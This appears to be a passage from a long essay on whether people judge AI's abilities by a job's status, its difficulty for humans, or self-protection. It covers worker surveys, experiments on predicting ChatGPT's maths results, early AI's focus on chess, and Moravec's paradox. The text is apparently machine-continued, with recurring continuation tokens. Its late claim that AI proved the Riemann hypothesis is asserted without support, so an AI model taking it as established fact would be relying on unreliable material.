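Self-protection is a simpler explanation than status for much of what people say about automation. People don't like to think that a machine could replace them, and those with prestigious jobs have more to lose. A lawyer who says that AI can't handle contracts may be defending their income, without considering whether law has a higher status than cleaning.

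People tend to worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In Pew's 2016 survey, about 80 percent of workers expected their own profession to exist in its current form 50 years later (Fortune, 2016), although most Americans expected machines to be doing much of today's work by then. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of respondents in the US and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. IÉSEG's *Workplace automation* describes interviews with employees in a range of jobs, who generally thought that other roles were more at risk than their own, or that they were safer than other people in the same role.

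People may still be right about their own jobs, because a quarter of workers might really be in danger. Checking this requires a separate estimate for each person's occupation. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) asked 3,012 German workers in 2022 what percentage of their occupation's core activities could be automated, which is close to a pure question about capability. They compared the answers with scores from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, where experts identify which of each occupation's core tasks existing technology could fully automate.

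About two-thirds of workers (67.5 percent) guessed too low, 21.4 percent guessed too high, and the rest were within five percentage points of the score. The correlation between guesses and scores was 0.2. In occupations that scored below 50 percent, the median guess was 20 percent and the median score was 25 percent. In occupations that scored 50 percent or higher, the median guess was 30 percent and the median score was 75 percent.

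Workers in both groups gave similar answers, and guessing "25 percent" for every job would have produced almost the same errors. The much larger error in the highly automatable jobs could therefore come from people having little idea where their own job stands, rather than from denial among those most at risk. The low guesses across all jobs do fit self-protection. Workers in the highly automatable jobs were slightly less confident in their answers, so a few may have suspected that their jobs were at risk.

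These results fit poorly with the status heuristic. Lergetporer and colleagues point out that highly automatable occupations often require less skill, which usually means less prestige. If workers judged their own jobs by status, many people in those occupations should have rated their jobs as highly automatable, but they didn't. Either people don't apply the heuristic to themselves, or self-protection outweighs it. The automatability scores described technology as of 2019, so the workers were underestimating machines that already existed rather than failing to foresee chatbots.

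Employers have less reason than their staff to protect the staff's jobs, but they also underestimate how much of those jobs can be automated. The employers in *Beliefs about Bots*, who were German tax advisers, estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations software could do. They ranked the occupations in roughly the same order as the experts, with tax clerks the most automatable, then certified tax assistants, then auditors and tax advisers. But most of them underestimated all four. They could have got the order right by relying on prestige, since clerks rank below advisers, or on their close knowledge of the work.

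When the researchers showed employers the expert figures, the employers raised their estimates more for clerks and assistants than for auditors and advisers. They may have been judging the jobs by status, but they may also have been protecting themselves, because "adviser" was their own profession.

Recent surveys suggest that people are becoming more worried about their own jobs. In *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025), about a third of US workers said AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker estimated a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Yet job postings and layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI had shown no statistically significant response to its spread. If these workers misjudged their risk, they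 overestimated it, whereas a self-protective bias would have led them to underestimate it.

The type of worker who worries may also have changed. Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016) found that people in physical or manual jobs were more concerned than others about several threats to their work. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Among white-collar workers, 40 percent thought AI was likely to replace their own job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

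The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the difference between their results doesn't clearly show that opinion has reversed. But the 2026 result is the opposite of what we would expect if people judged their own jobs by status. The most likely reason is that many office workers have now seen a chatbot do part of their job, while few cleaners have seen a robot that can do theirs. That would fit the prediction that any status effect should fade as people use AI more. The result doesn't show whether these office workers still use status to judge jobs they know nothing about.

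Self-protection, in the narrow sense of rating one's own job as safe, can't explain the main result of *Predicting the Future of Work*. The list had 542 occupations, so hardly anyone's answers would have been mostly about their own job. People might also favor jobs similar to their own, which could explain the result. If a sample contains many graduates with office jobs, and they think office work in general is safe, prestigious occupations will be rated safe even if nobody considered prestige.

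Comparing respondents by occupation would settle this fairly easily. If cleaners and warehouse workers also think law is safer than cleaning, they aren't protecting their own kind of work, and status becomes a better explanation. If they think cleaning is safer, the pattern in the full sample mostly reflects who was surveyed.

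## Is the cue status, or what humans find hard?

There is much better evidence that people judge AI by what humans find hard than that they judge it by status. Judging by human difficulty, which is called human projection, leads to many of the same guesses as judging by status, because most prestigious work takes long training. But researchers have tested human projection by asking people directly how well AI would do and paying them for accurate answers.

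The idea was familiar to AI researchers before chatbots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed it as a fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), under the heading "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard". *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) measured how far ordinary users believe it.

### Why an easy mistake looks so damning

Dreyfuss and Raux start with an "ability model" of how people judge each other. In it, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a single level of difficulty. People with more ability do better at every task, and everyone does worse at harder tasks. Succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one.

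Suppose strong students solve 98 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while weak students solve 80 percent and 10 percent. A weak student is then ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem (20 percent against 2), but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one (90 percent against 40). So a teacher who sees a new student fail an easy problem has good reason to think the student is weak, but learns much less from a failure on a hard one. The teacher learns more from a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, because strong students are six times as likely as weak ones to solve the hard problem.

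This is a sensible way to judge people, and exam boards score tests with models of the same kind. It goes wrong for AI if people use the wrong measure of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that someone perceives a task to have for AI as

λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). A person with a high λ who sees AI fail something a child could do will conclude that it is hopeless at everything harder. As Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, people overreact to "both hard successes and easy mistakes".

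*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests why this reasoning might work better for judging people than for judging machines. It argues that AI lacks some of the processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work, and that our intuitions about how AI's behaviour carries over between tasks are therefore "dramatically off the mark".

### Guessing ChatGPT's maths results

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international series of school mathematics tests. The problems went from fourth grade to high school level. They had adults attempt the problems online and defined each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave every problem to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

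ChatGPT, running the now-obsolete GPT-3.5, got 82 percent right, and people got 67 percent. The model was useful for this experiment because its mistakes had almost no relation to what people found hard. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those that almost everyone could solve, and human difficulty explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its results.

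Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant answered ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. The instructions did not mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

| | Guesses about a person | Guesses about ChatGPT |
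|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 64% | 80% |
| Predicted success, easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% |
| Predicted success, hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% |
| Change in predicted success for each extra 1% of people who fail | −0.65 points | −0.32 points |

Participants rated ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem about 10 percentage points lower if 50 percent of people failed it than if 20 percent did. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed with how hard people found the problem, so participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

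The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people, but participants may have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. So the shallower slope doesn't necessarily mean that participants only half believed that human difficulty applied to ChatGPT.

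They also changed their minds about ChatGPT much as the ability model predicts. Each participant made a guess about one of the hardest problems, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and guessed again. According to the estimates, seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised people's guesses by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

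### Choosing when to use AI

Projection could wear off once people have seen enough of an AI's results. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether a person or an AI should attempt a maths problem, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school ones to the AI. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems at each level.

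Someone who projects fully can't settle on that policy and will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing. If it beats people at hard problems, they will conclude that it is more capable than people and must beat them at easy ones too.

Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other 58 saw a "black box" described in impersonal language, which Dreyfuss and Raux expected to discourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent in the black box group. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73 percent of the black box group.

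So most people chose correctly even with Morgan, and only a minority showed full projection. The black box also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, but the gap in full adoption was still about 20 points after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for this. An earlier round with 150 and 159 participants had also found less full adoption with the black box, but no increase in the best choice. Many of those participants seemed unaware of which problems were harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by school level and repeated the experiment. The result for full adoption, which appeared in both rounds, is therefore more convincing than the one for the best choice.

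They also ran a field study with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that answers each question by picking from a stock of answers that humans have checked. When it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

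The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from a chatbot, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for 451 of the parents and strange ones for the other 454. In the first group, 49 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent in the second. Over the next three weeks, only about 15 people in the first group (3.3 percent) and 6 in the second (1.3 percent) used the chatbot. The study supports the broader idea that people judge AI's mistakes by human standards, but it varied how strange the mistakes were rather than how difficult the questions were.

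*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found less evidence that mistakes on easy tasks put people off. It tested the prediction that people would use a tool less after seeing it fail easy tasks than after seeing it fail hard ones. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. The difficulty of the failed tasks did seem to affect how well people expected the tool to perform, so they may believe that AI struggles with what humans find hard, without always acting on that belief.

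### Generalising across subjects

When people judge what AI can do, they consider whether two tasks are related as well as how hard each one is. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people using an AI's answer to one question to predict how it would do on another. The questions came from 79 sets of test questions, on subjects from mathematics and literature to law and business. Participants guessed how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their guess.

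For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their guess. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds. It predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change people's beliefs about arithmetic, while a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change their beliefs about a question on metabolism. On average, the model predicted a 46 percent chance that people would change their guess after a wrong answer, and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

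One of Vafa and colleagues' examples looks a lot like the ability model. People rarely change their view of whether AI can answer a complex chemistry question after it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to change it if AI gets the colour question wrong. Vafa and colleagues warn that this doesn't hold for every pair of questions, and they didn't measure how hard the questions were for people.

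These generalisations can make a better AI less useful. Vafa and colleagues estimated, for eight models, how well the beliefs of people who had seen one answer from a model would match its results. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest for users who wanted to be 99 percent sure, though the scores were very close (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model). Its correct answers made people too confident about questions it would get wrong.

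### How good a guide is human difficulty?

Human difficulty predicts AI difficulty better than GPT-3.5's maths results suggest. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. It rated each item's difficulty by how likely people thought the average person was to fail it. The models gave fewer correct answers as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high in almost all cases.

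The results probably differ partly because Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty. Their sums had up to 100 digits, and their anagrams ran from 3 letters to 20. Someone who projects human difficulty onto AI would correctly expect it to do worse on the longer anagrams.

But the models still failed some very easy items. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. People who assumed it would get easy questions right would have trusted some wrong answers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

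The link between human and AI difficulty is weaker in some recent tests, partly because the models now get nearly everything right. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), 70.4 percent of the questions in the hardest third for humans were solved by more than 90 percent of the 21 models. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with medical students on thousands of exam questions. Human and AI difficulty correlated at only 0.32 for the exam taken after the second year and 0.33 for the one after the fifth.

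Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 96 and 99 percent on the text questions that at most 30 percent of medical students got right, so anyone who expected AI to fail those questions would have been wrong almost every time. Human difficulty still helped predict which questions the models would miss. Of the 416 questions that at least two of the top models got wrong, only 52 were among the hardest for students, but that is about twice the overlap expected by chance.

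Other measures of human difficulty may better predict what AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, finds that how long a task takes people predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Projecting human difficulty onto AI can therefore be reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it an error, since a user who knows little about AI has few better ways to guess.

### Expecting help with easy and hard tasks

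But people don't treat AI exactly like another person. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked people how long 24 simple tasks would take, such as naming one Olympic medallist or, in the harder version, ten. On average, participants expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds, but expected a "highly intelligent" person to save only 17. AI actually saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no detectable time on the easy ones.

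In a larger set of studies with 2,691 participants, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, the same group found a similar mistake (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On easy versions of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower, mostly because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. People said they would use AI for 20 percent of easy versions and 46 percent of harder ones, but they used it for 38 and 57 percent.

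People were keener to use AI on the tasks they found harder, but this doesn't necessarily contradict human projection. All of these tasks took under five minutes, and participants probably assumed that AI could do every one of them. They wanted help most where the work was most tiresome. Asking people when they would use AI is therefore a poor way to find out what they think it can do, or to test for a status effect.

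### What the experiments leave open

We can't tell from these studies whether status has an effect of its own. Dreyfuss and Raux used only school mathematics, so status hardly varied from one problem to the next. Their results show that people go by how hard a task is for humans when status is roughly constant. People might also use status when they compare a judge's work with a cleaner's.

The experiment also made difficulty unusually hard to ignore, because participants had to answer each problem before guessing how ChatGPT would do, and so had just felt how hard it was. People answering a survey about AI and surgeons haven't just tried surgery. Without that experience, they may use the work's status to guess how hard it is for humans, in which case both hypotheses would be partly right.

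Human projection also can't explain everything in the surveys. Most people would learn to drive a truck sooner than to write software, yet Americans told Pew that truck drivers' jobs were the safer ones. Projection and status both predict the opposite order, although Pew asked about job losses rather than what AI can do.

The best sign that status has a separate effect is still the experiment in which people thought the same job was safer from automation if it was in a prestigious industry. However, the participants weren't asked what AI can do.

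### A design that would separate the two

Researchers could separate status from human difficulty with a crossed design, which includes hard and easy tasks at both high and low status. These are some candidates:

| | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for people | Telling cancerous moles from harmless ones in photographs (dermatologist) | Telling male day-old chicks from female ones in photographs (hatchery worker) |
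| Easy for people | Checking that a client has signed every page (lawyer) | Checking that a customer has signed every page (car-hire clerk) |

One group of people would attempt the tasks after equal training, and the researchers would keep only the pairs in which both tasks had similar failure rates. A second group would rate the status of the tasks. A third group would guess how often a current AI system succeeds at the tasks, without attempting any themselves. Each person in this group would see only one task from each pair, so that the comparison isn't obvious.

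The AI should then attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, to show also whose guesses were wrong. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier studies and found that researchers had estimated difficulty for humans and for AI independently. They proposed an experiment to make the two estimates comparable.

Suppose people give AI a 55 percent chance on the moles, 65 percent on the chicks, 85 percent on the lawyer's pages and 95 percent on the clerk's. Difficulty lowers their guesses by 30 points, and high status lowers them by 10. The two guesses in each row would be the same if people judged only by what humans find hard, and the two in each column would be the same if they judged only by status.

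Telling half of the guessers how often people fail each task would also help. If the status gap disappears for them, status was affecting guesses by making tasks seem harder for humans. If it remains, people are using status directly, or something else that goes with it.

The most obvious other difference between the two tasks is how much data AI could learn from. The internet has far more photographs of moles than of chicks' undersides, so a well-informed person might expect AI to be better at the dermatologist's task. That expectation would hide a status effect in this pair, and differences in data could exaggerate one in other pairs. The researchers would need dozens of pairs, matched as closely as possible on how much material AI could learn from. If status shifts guesses by 0.2 standard deviations, they would also need about 400 people in each group for a simple comparison to have an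 80 percent chance of detecting it.

A second test, borrowed from the ability model, could use the same tasks. Researchers could show people an AI failing either the hatchery worker's task or the dermatologist's, then ask how well it would do at something else. If people assume low-status work is easy, they should lose more confidence in the AI when it fails the hatchery worker's task, even though both tasks are equally hard for humans to do.

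An easier first step would be to reanalyse the data that Vafa and colleagues released, which include people's guesses about each question before they saw any AI answer. Researchers would have to add status ratings for the subjects and human failure rates for the questions. Because the questions all come from AI tests, the data could show whether people expect AI to find law harder than business, but not how hard they expect it to find cleaning hotel rooms.

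## Did the prestige of chess and mathematics mislead early AI researchers?

Prestige probably helped draw early AI researchers to chess and mathematics, but there is much less evidence that it misled them about how hard those tasks would be for machines. They expected a computer to become world chess champion decades before one did, whereas people who judge difficulty by status should overestimate how long machines will take to master prestigious tasks. Their worst misjudgements were about seeing and moving, and the low status of those skills is only one possible reason.

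### Why chess?

AI became a field in the mid-1950s, and several of its first successes were in work that people associate with intelligence. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Five years later James Slagle's program SAINT solved 84 of 86 problems in symbolic calculus, most of them from first-year exams at MIT.

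Researchers expected even more from chess. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon called it the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Nobody had shown that chess used the same abilities as physics or law, so they seem to have judged it largely by its reputation.

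The historian Nathan Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that people had long linked chess with kings, scholars and individual genius, and took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was using for chess. He called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used for much of their early work.

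Many of the researchers also liked chess, so the assumption that good chess players were intelligent flattered them. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who both worked on chess programs, were keen amateur players, and companies hiring programmers in the 1950s and 1960s looked for people who played.

### What Brooks accused the field of

The best-known accusation comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI researchers had in effect equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, proving theorems and solving word problems in algebra. Small children can effortlessly tell a coffee cup from a chair or walk from the bedroom to the living room, so, in Brooks's account, the researchers didn't think these tasks took intelligence.

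Taken literally, this is a charge of human projection, since "challenging" refers to difficulty. But difficulty alone can't explain the choice of tasks. Highly educated male scientists presumably also found it challenging to soothe a baby or dance a tango, and neither became a standard test of machine intelligence. The researchers must also have ranked some skills above others, unless they left these out because they had no way to test them.

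Other critics give status a larger role. According to the Computer History Museum, AI's founders inherited a Western philosophical tradition that placed logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social skills. Stephen Cave, in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that the concept of intelligence itself carries such values, because people have used it to justify the dominance of some groups over others. These arguments about the origins of the founders' ideas make it plausible that status affected which tasks researchers admired, but they don't show how hard any researcher thought a task was to program.

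Brooks was also criticising his rivals, since he had already argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) for building robots that sense and act instead of programs that manipulate symbols. His case is stronger because one of those rivals, Newell, partly agreed with him. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Newell recalls that the AI community saw recognising letters, speech or pictures as "relatively trivial" in intellectual depth compared with solving problems.

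However, many people did work on recognition. Newell describes the AI of the early 1960s as a single, somewhat chaotic field, in which researchers working on recognition and those working on chess and theorems knew each other's work and went to the same conferences. The two groups then split, and by 1971 the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Early AI looks obsessed with chess and theorems partly because the researchers who were teaching machines to read and listen ended up in a field with a different name.

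### Clear rules and cheap tests

The rival explanation is that researchers picked tasks they could program. Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, gave practical reasons for his choice, none of which apply to a task like soothing a baby. The allowed moves and the goal are sharply defined, and the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. A chessboard is also a grid of 64 squares, which suits a digital computer.

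Chess also gave researchers ready-made data and a ready-made way to measure progress. Players had been writing down their games for generations, in a notation that was easy to convert for a computer, so programmers could test a change against old matches and puzzles. Tournament players had numerical ratings, which let researchers show that a program had improved from one year to the next. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, proposed computer chess as a general measure of how far AI still was from its goals.

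Minimax, the method that came to dominate chess programming, needs very little knowledge of chess. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on for several turns, then scores each resulting position, perhaps by counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the program either 9 points ahead or 5 behind, while another allows replies that leave it either 1 point ahead or level. A sensible opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, and the program plays the second.

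No computer can follow every line of play in chess to the end. Ensmenger gives figures of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical game, which imply a number of possible games more than 130 digits long. But a faster computer can look further ahead, so chess programs kept improving as hardware did, with few new ideas. This progress was valuable in the 1970s, when AI was short of successes and governments were cutting its funding.

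The tools available to early researchers also explain much of their preference for mathematics. *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022) attributes much of the early confidence to the power of logic, on which computers run. Brooks, in *Intelligence without reason*, argues that the design of computers shaped researchers' models of thought. Newell also thought that researchers chose the tasks that best suited their methods. People who wrote programs to manipulate symbols found puzzles and proofs easiest to approach, while those who used networks of continuous quantities found recognition easier.

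Comparing chess with Go helps to separate these explanations. Go also has clear rules, a grid and an obvious winner. Ensmenger points out that early researchers tried Go, checkers and Nim too, but came to favor chess because of the culture around it. Chess was better known outside Asia, and it had prestige, a large literature and a network of tournaments. So clear rules probably explain why researchers chose board games over the things babies can do, while prestige is one of several reasons why they chose chess over other board games.

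Go was also much harder for computers than chess. When Ensmenger was writing, the best Go programs were still only as good as an advanced amateur, because Go has too many possible moves for minimax to search. Someone who used prestige to judge which game was harder for computers would have been wrong in the West but right in East Asia, where Go has more prestige.

### What they got wrong

A researcher can choose a prestigious task such as chess because it will impress the newspapers and still estimate accurately how long success will take. To show that prestige misled early AI researchers in the way the status heuristic predicts, we need to know how difficult they expected these tasks to be.

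Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years later. The status heuristic should have led them to overestimate how long chess would take, but they underestimated it. They were optimistic about nearly everything, though. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

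A well-known proposal from 1966 suggests that some early AI researchers expected humbler skills to come sooner than chess and mathematics. In it, Seymour Papert of MIT planned for a group of students to spend the summer building a significant part of a visual system. Computers became good at recognising objects only around 2012. Someone judging by status would expect vision to take a summer and chess a decade, but chess came first.

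Someone judging by human difficulty would also expect this order, because nearly everyone can see but few people can play master-level chess. The two forecasts also came from different people, and Papert was asking for part of a visual system, not human-level vision. The comparison is consistent with the status heuristic but is only weak evidence for it.

Prestige more plausibly misled researchers about what success at chess would show. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a successful chess machine would have to reach the core of human intellect, just as people who see AI solve a hard maths problem now conclude that it can do the easier ones. But Deep Blue won by evaluating 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. According to research Ensmenger cites, human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. John McCarthy, one of AI's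 founders, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing, which would have taught them some science but mainly produced very fast flies.

Some researchers had changed course much earlier. In the early 1970s, MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* described toy blocks and children's stories as better subjects for its work on language, common sense and vision than the traditional puzzles, games and theorems. Toy blocks and children's stories have little prestige. But a few blocks on a table, like chess, are simple and well defined, so this choice also fits the explanation that researchers choose problems on which they can make progress.

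### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is the classic statement of what had gone wrong, and Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made similar observations in the 1980s.

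Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has improved these abilities so much that we use them largely without noticing. We are "prodigious olympians" who make difficult things look easy. Abstract thought, he guessed, is less than 100,000 years old. We do it slowly and with effort because we are bad at it, and the effort makes us think the problems themselves are hard. A computer without our limitations may solve them with a fairly simple procedure.

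On this account, how hard a skill is for machines depends more on how long evolution has shaped it than on how easy it feels to people. Reading is effortless for most literate adults, but people have been doing it for only about five thousand years. Its ease would suggest that reading print is hard for machines, while its recency suggests that it is relatively easy. More recently, the AI researcher Ege Erdil has developed the evolutionary idea into a fuller account of which tasks are hard for AI.

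This explanation does not refer to status. Moravec's paradox is a claim about machines. Two more steps are needed to get from the paradox to the status heuristic, which is a claim about what people expect of machines.

For status to mislead people about what AI can do, they would have to respect recent, effortful skills more than old, effortless ones. They roughly do, since prestige goes with schooling, and old skills such as walking don't require it. But surgeons rank near the top for prestige in the United States, and much of their skill is in their eyes and hands. Bookkeepers rank in the middle, although they spend all day on the kind of symbols that computers were built to process. Status and Moravec's paradox therefore both imply that surgery is harder to mechanise than bookkeeping. Status also implies that mathematics is harder to mechanise than hotel cleaning, while the paradox implies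 the opposite.

The status heuristic also requires people to use this respect when they guess what machines can do, and Moravec offers no evidence that they do. If we had such evidence from elsewhere, his paradox would explain why the heuristic goes wrong, because high-status tasks would often be the easier ones for machines. But it would explain equally well why people go wrong when they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for machines. Someone could be astonished that a computer can play chess but can't pick up the pieces whether they had been judging by status or by effort.

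### Is the paradox even true?

Newell called a version of the paradox a myth five years before Moravec's book. In that version, higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate, while the abilities we share with animals are very difficult. He thought the myth arose because AI researchers looked down on recognition as a task, but he offered no measurements to refute the myth.

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objected that nobody had ever tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether one goes down as the other goes up. Instead, researchers think of the tasks they find interesting. These are Narayanan's examples:

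| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

According to Narayanan, researchers care about soccer because human players show that it can be done, and about web search because it makes people more productive. They ignore tic-tac-toe because it is trivial, and undeciphered scripts because they don't know how to make progress on them. People who look only at soccer and web search will naturally conclude that AI is good at what we find hard and bad at what we find easy.

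A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four boxes, so human difficulty and AI difficulty are unrelated. Researchers remember all the tasks like soccer and web search, but only 10 like tic-tac-toe and 10 like undeciphered scripts. They would see a strong paradox, because the correlation between human and AI difficulty is about −0.82 among the tasks they remember, although it is zero across all 400.

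Narayanan's argument shows that the usual examples are poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the paradox is false. A fair sample is also hard to define, because there are endless trivial tasks, and including more of them will weaken the paradox without telling us anything useful. For questions about jobs, it would make more sense to sample paid work in proportion to the hours people spend on it. That sample would include a lot of cleaning and driving, and very few trivial tasks like tic-tac-toe.

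Zhou and colleagues found that language models did worse on items that people think are harder, which is the opposite of Moravec's paradox. But all of their tasks used text, so both patterns could hold. AI might be better at text than at physical work, as the paradox suggests, and still do worse on a long anagram than on a short one.

Supporters of the paradox can also drop examples that no longer fit it. Narayanan points out that they used to cite computer vision as a typical hard problem, until deep learning (training large neural networks on data) brought a breakthrough around 2012, and few people mention it now. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec was writing, so anyone who expected vision to stay hard because evolution had spent so long on it was wrong. Narayanan warns that robotics could surprise people in the same way.

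### Reasoning in closed and open domains

Narayanan is just as doubtful about the paradox's other claim, that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs that impressed Moravec, such as the 1970s planning system STRIPS, could work out how to stack blocks but failed outside tidy settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which supporters of the paradox themselves list as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill and that it depends on much older abilities. He says that replacing human experts with AI in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research is "still very much unsolved", and in much of his work he assumes that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

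As of late 2026, the claim about superhuman reasoning no longer holds in mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which it proved with a mathematician's guidance. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). One of Narayanan's more specific suggestions has held up better. He proposed that a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to get quick and accurate feedback, limits AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won. Nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly and accurately, but a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

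Mathematics is still more open-ended than chess. The rules for checking a proof are fixed, but the mathematician has to decide which ideas to try and may have to invent new ones. AI can evidently do very well at such an open-ended task if someone can check the result.

AI has done worse at research where feedback is slower or less certain. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, the better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Neither finding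 shows a permanent limit, and the evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Lawyers and mathematicians have about equal prestige in the United States, so status would not have helped anyone predict that AI would produce great proofs before great legal arguments.

### Losing status to a machine

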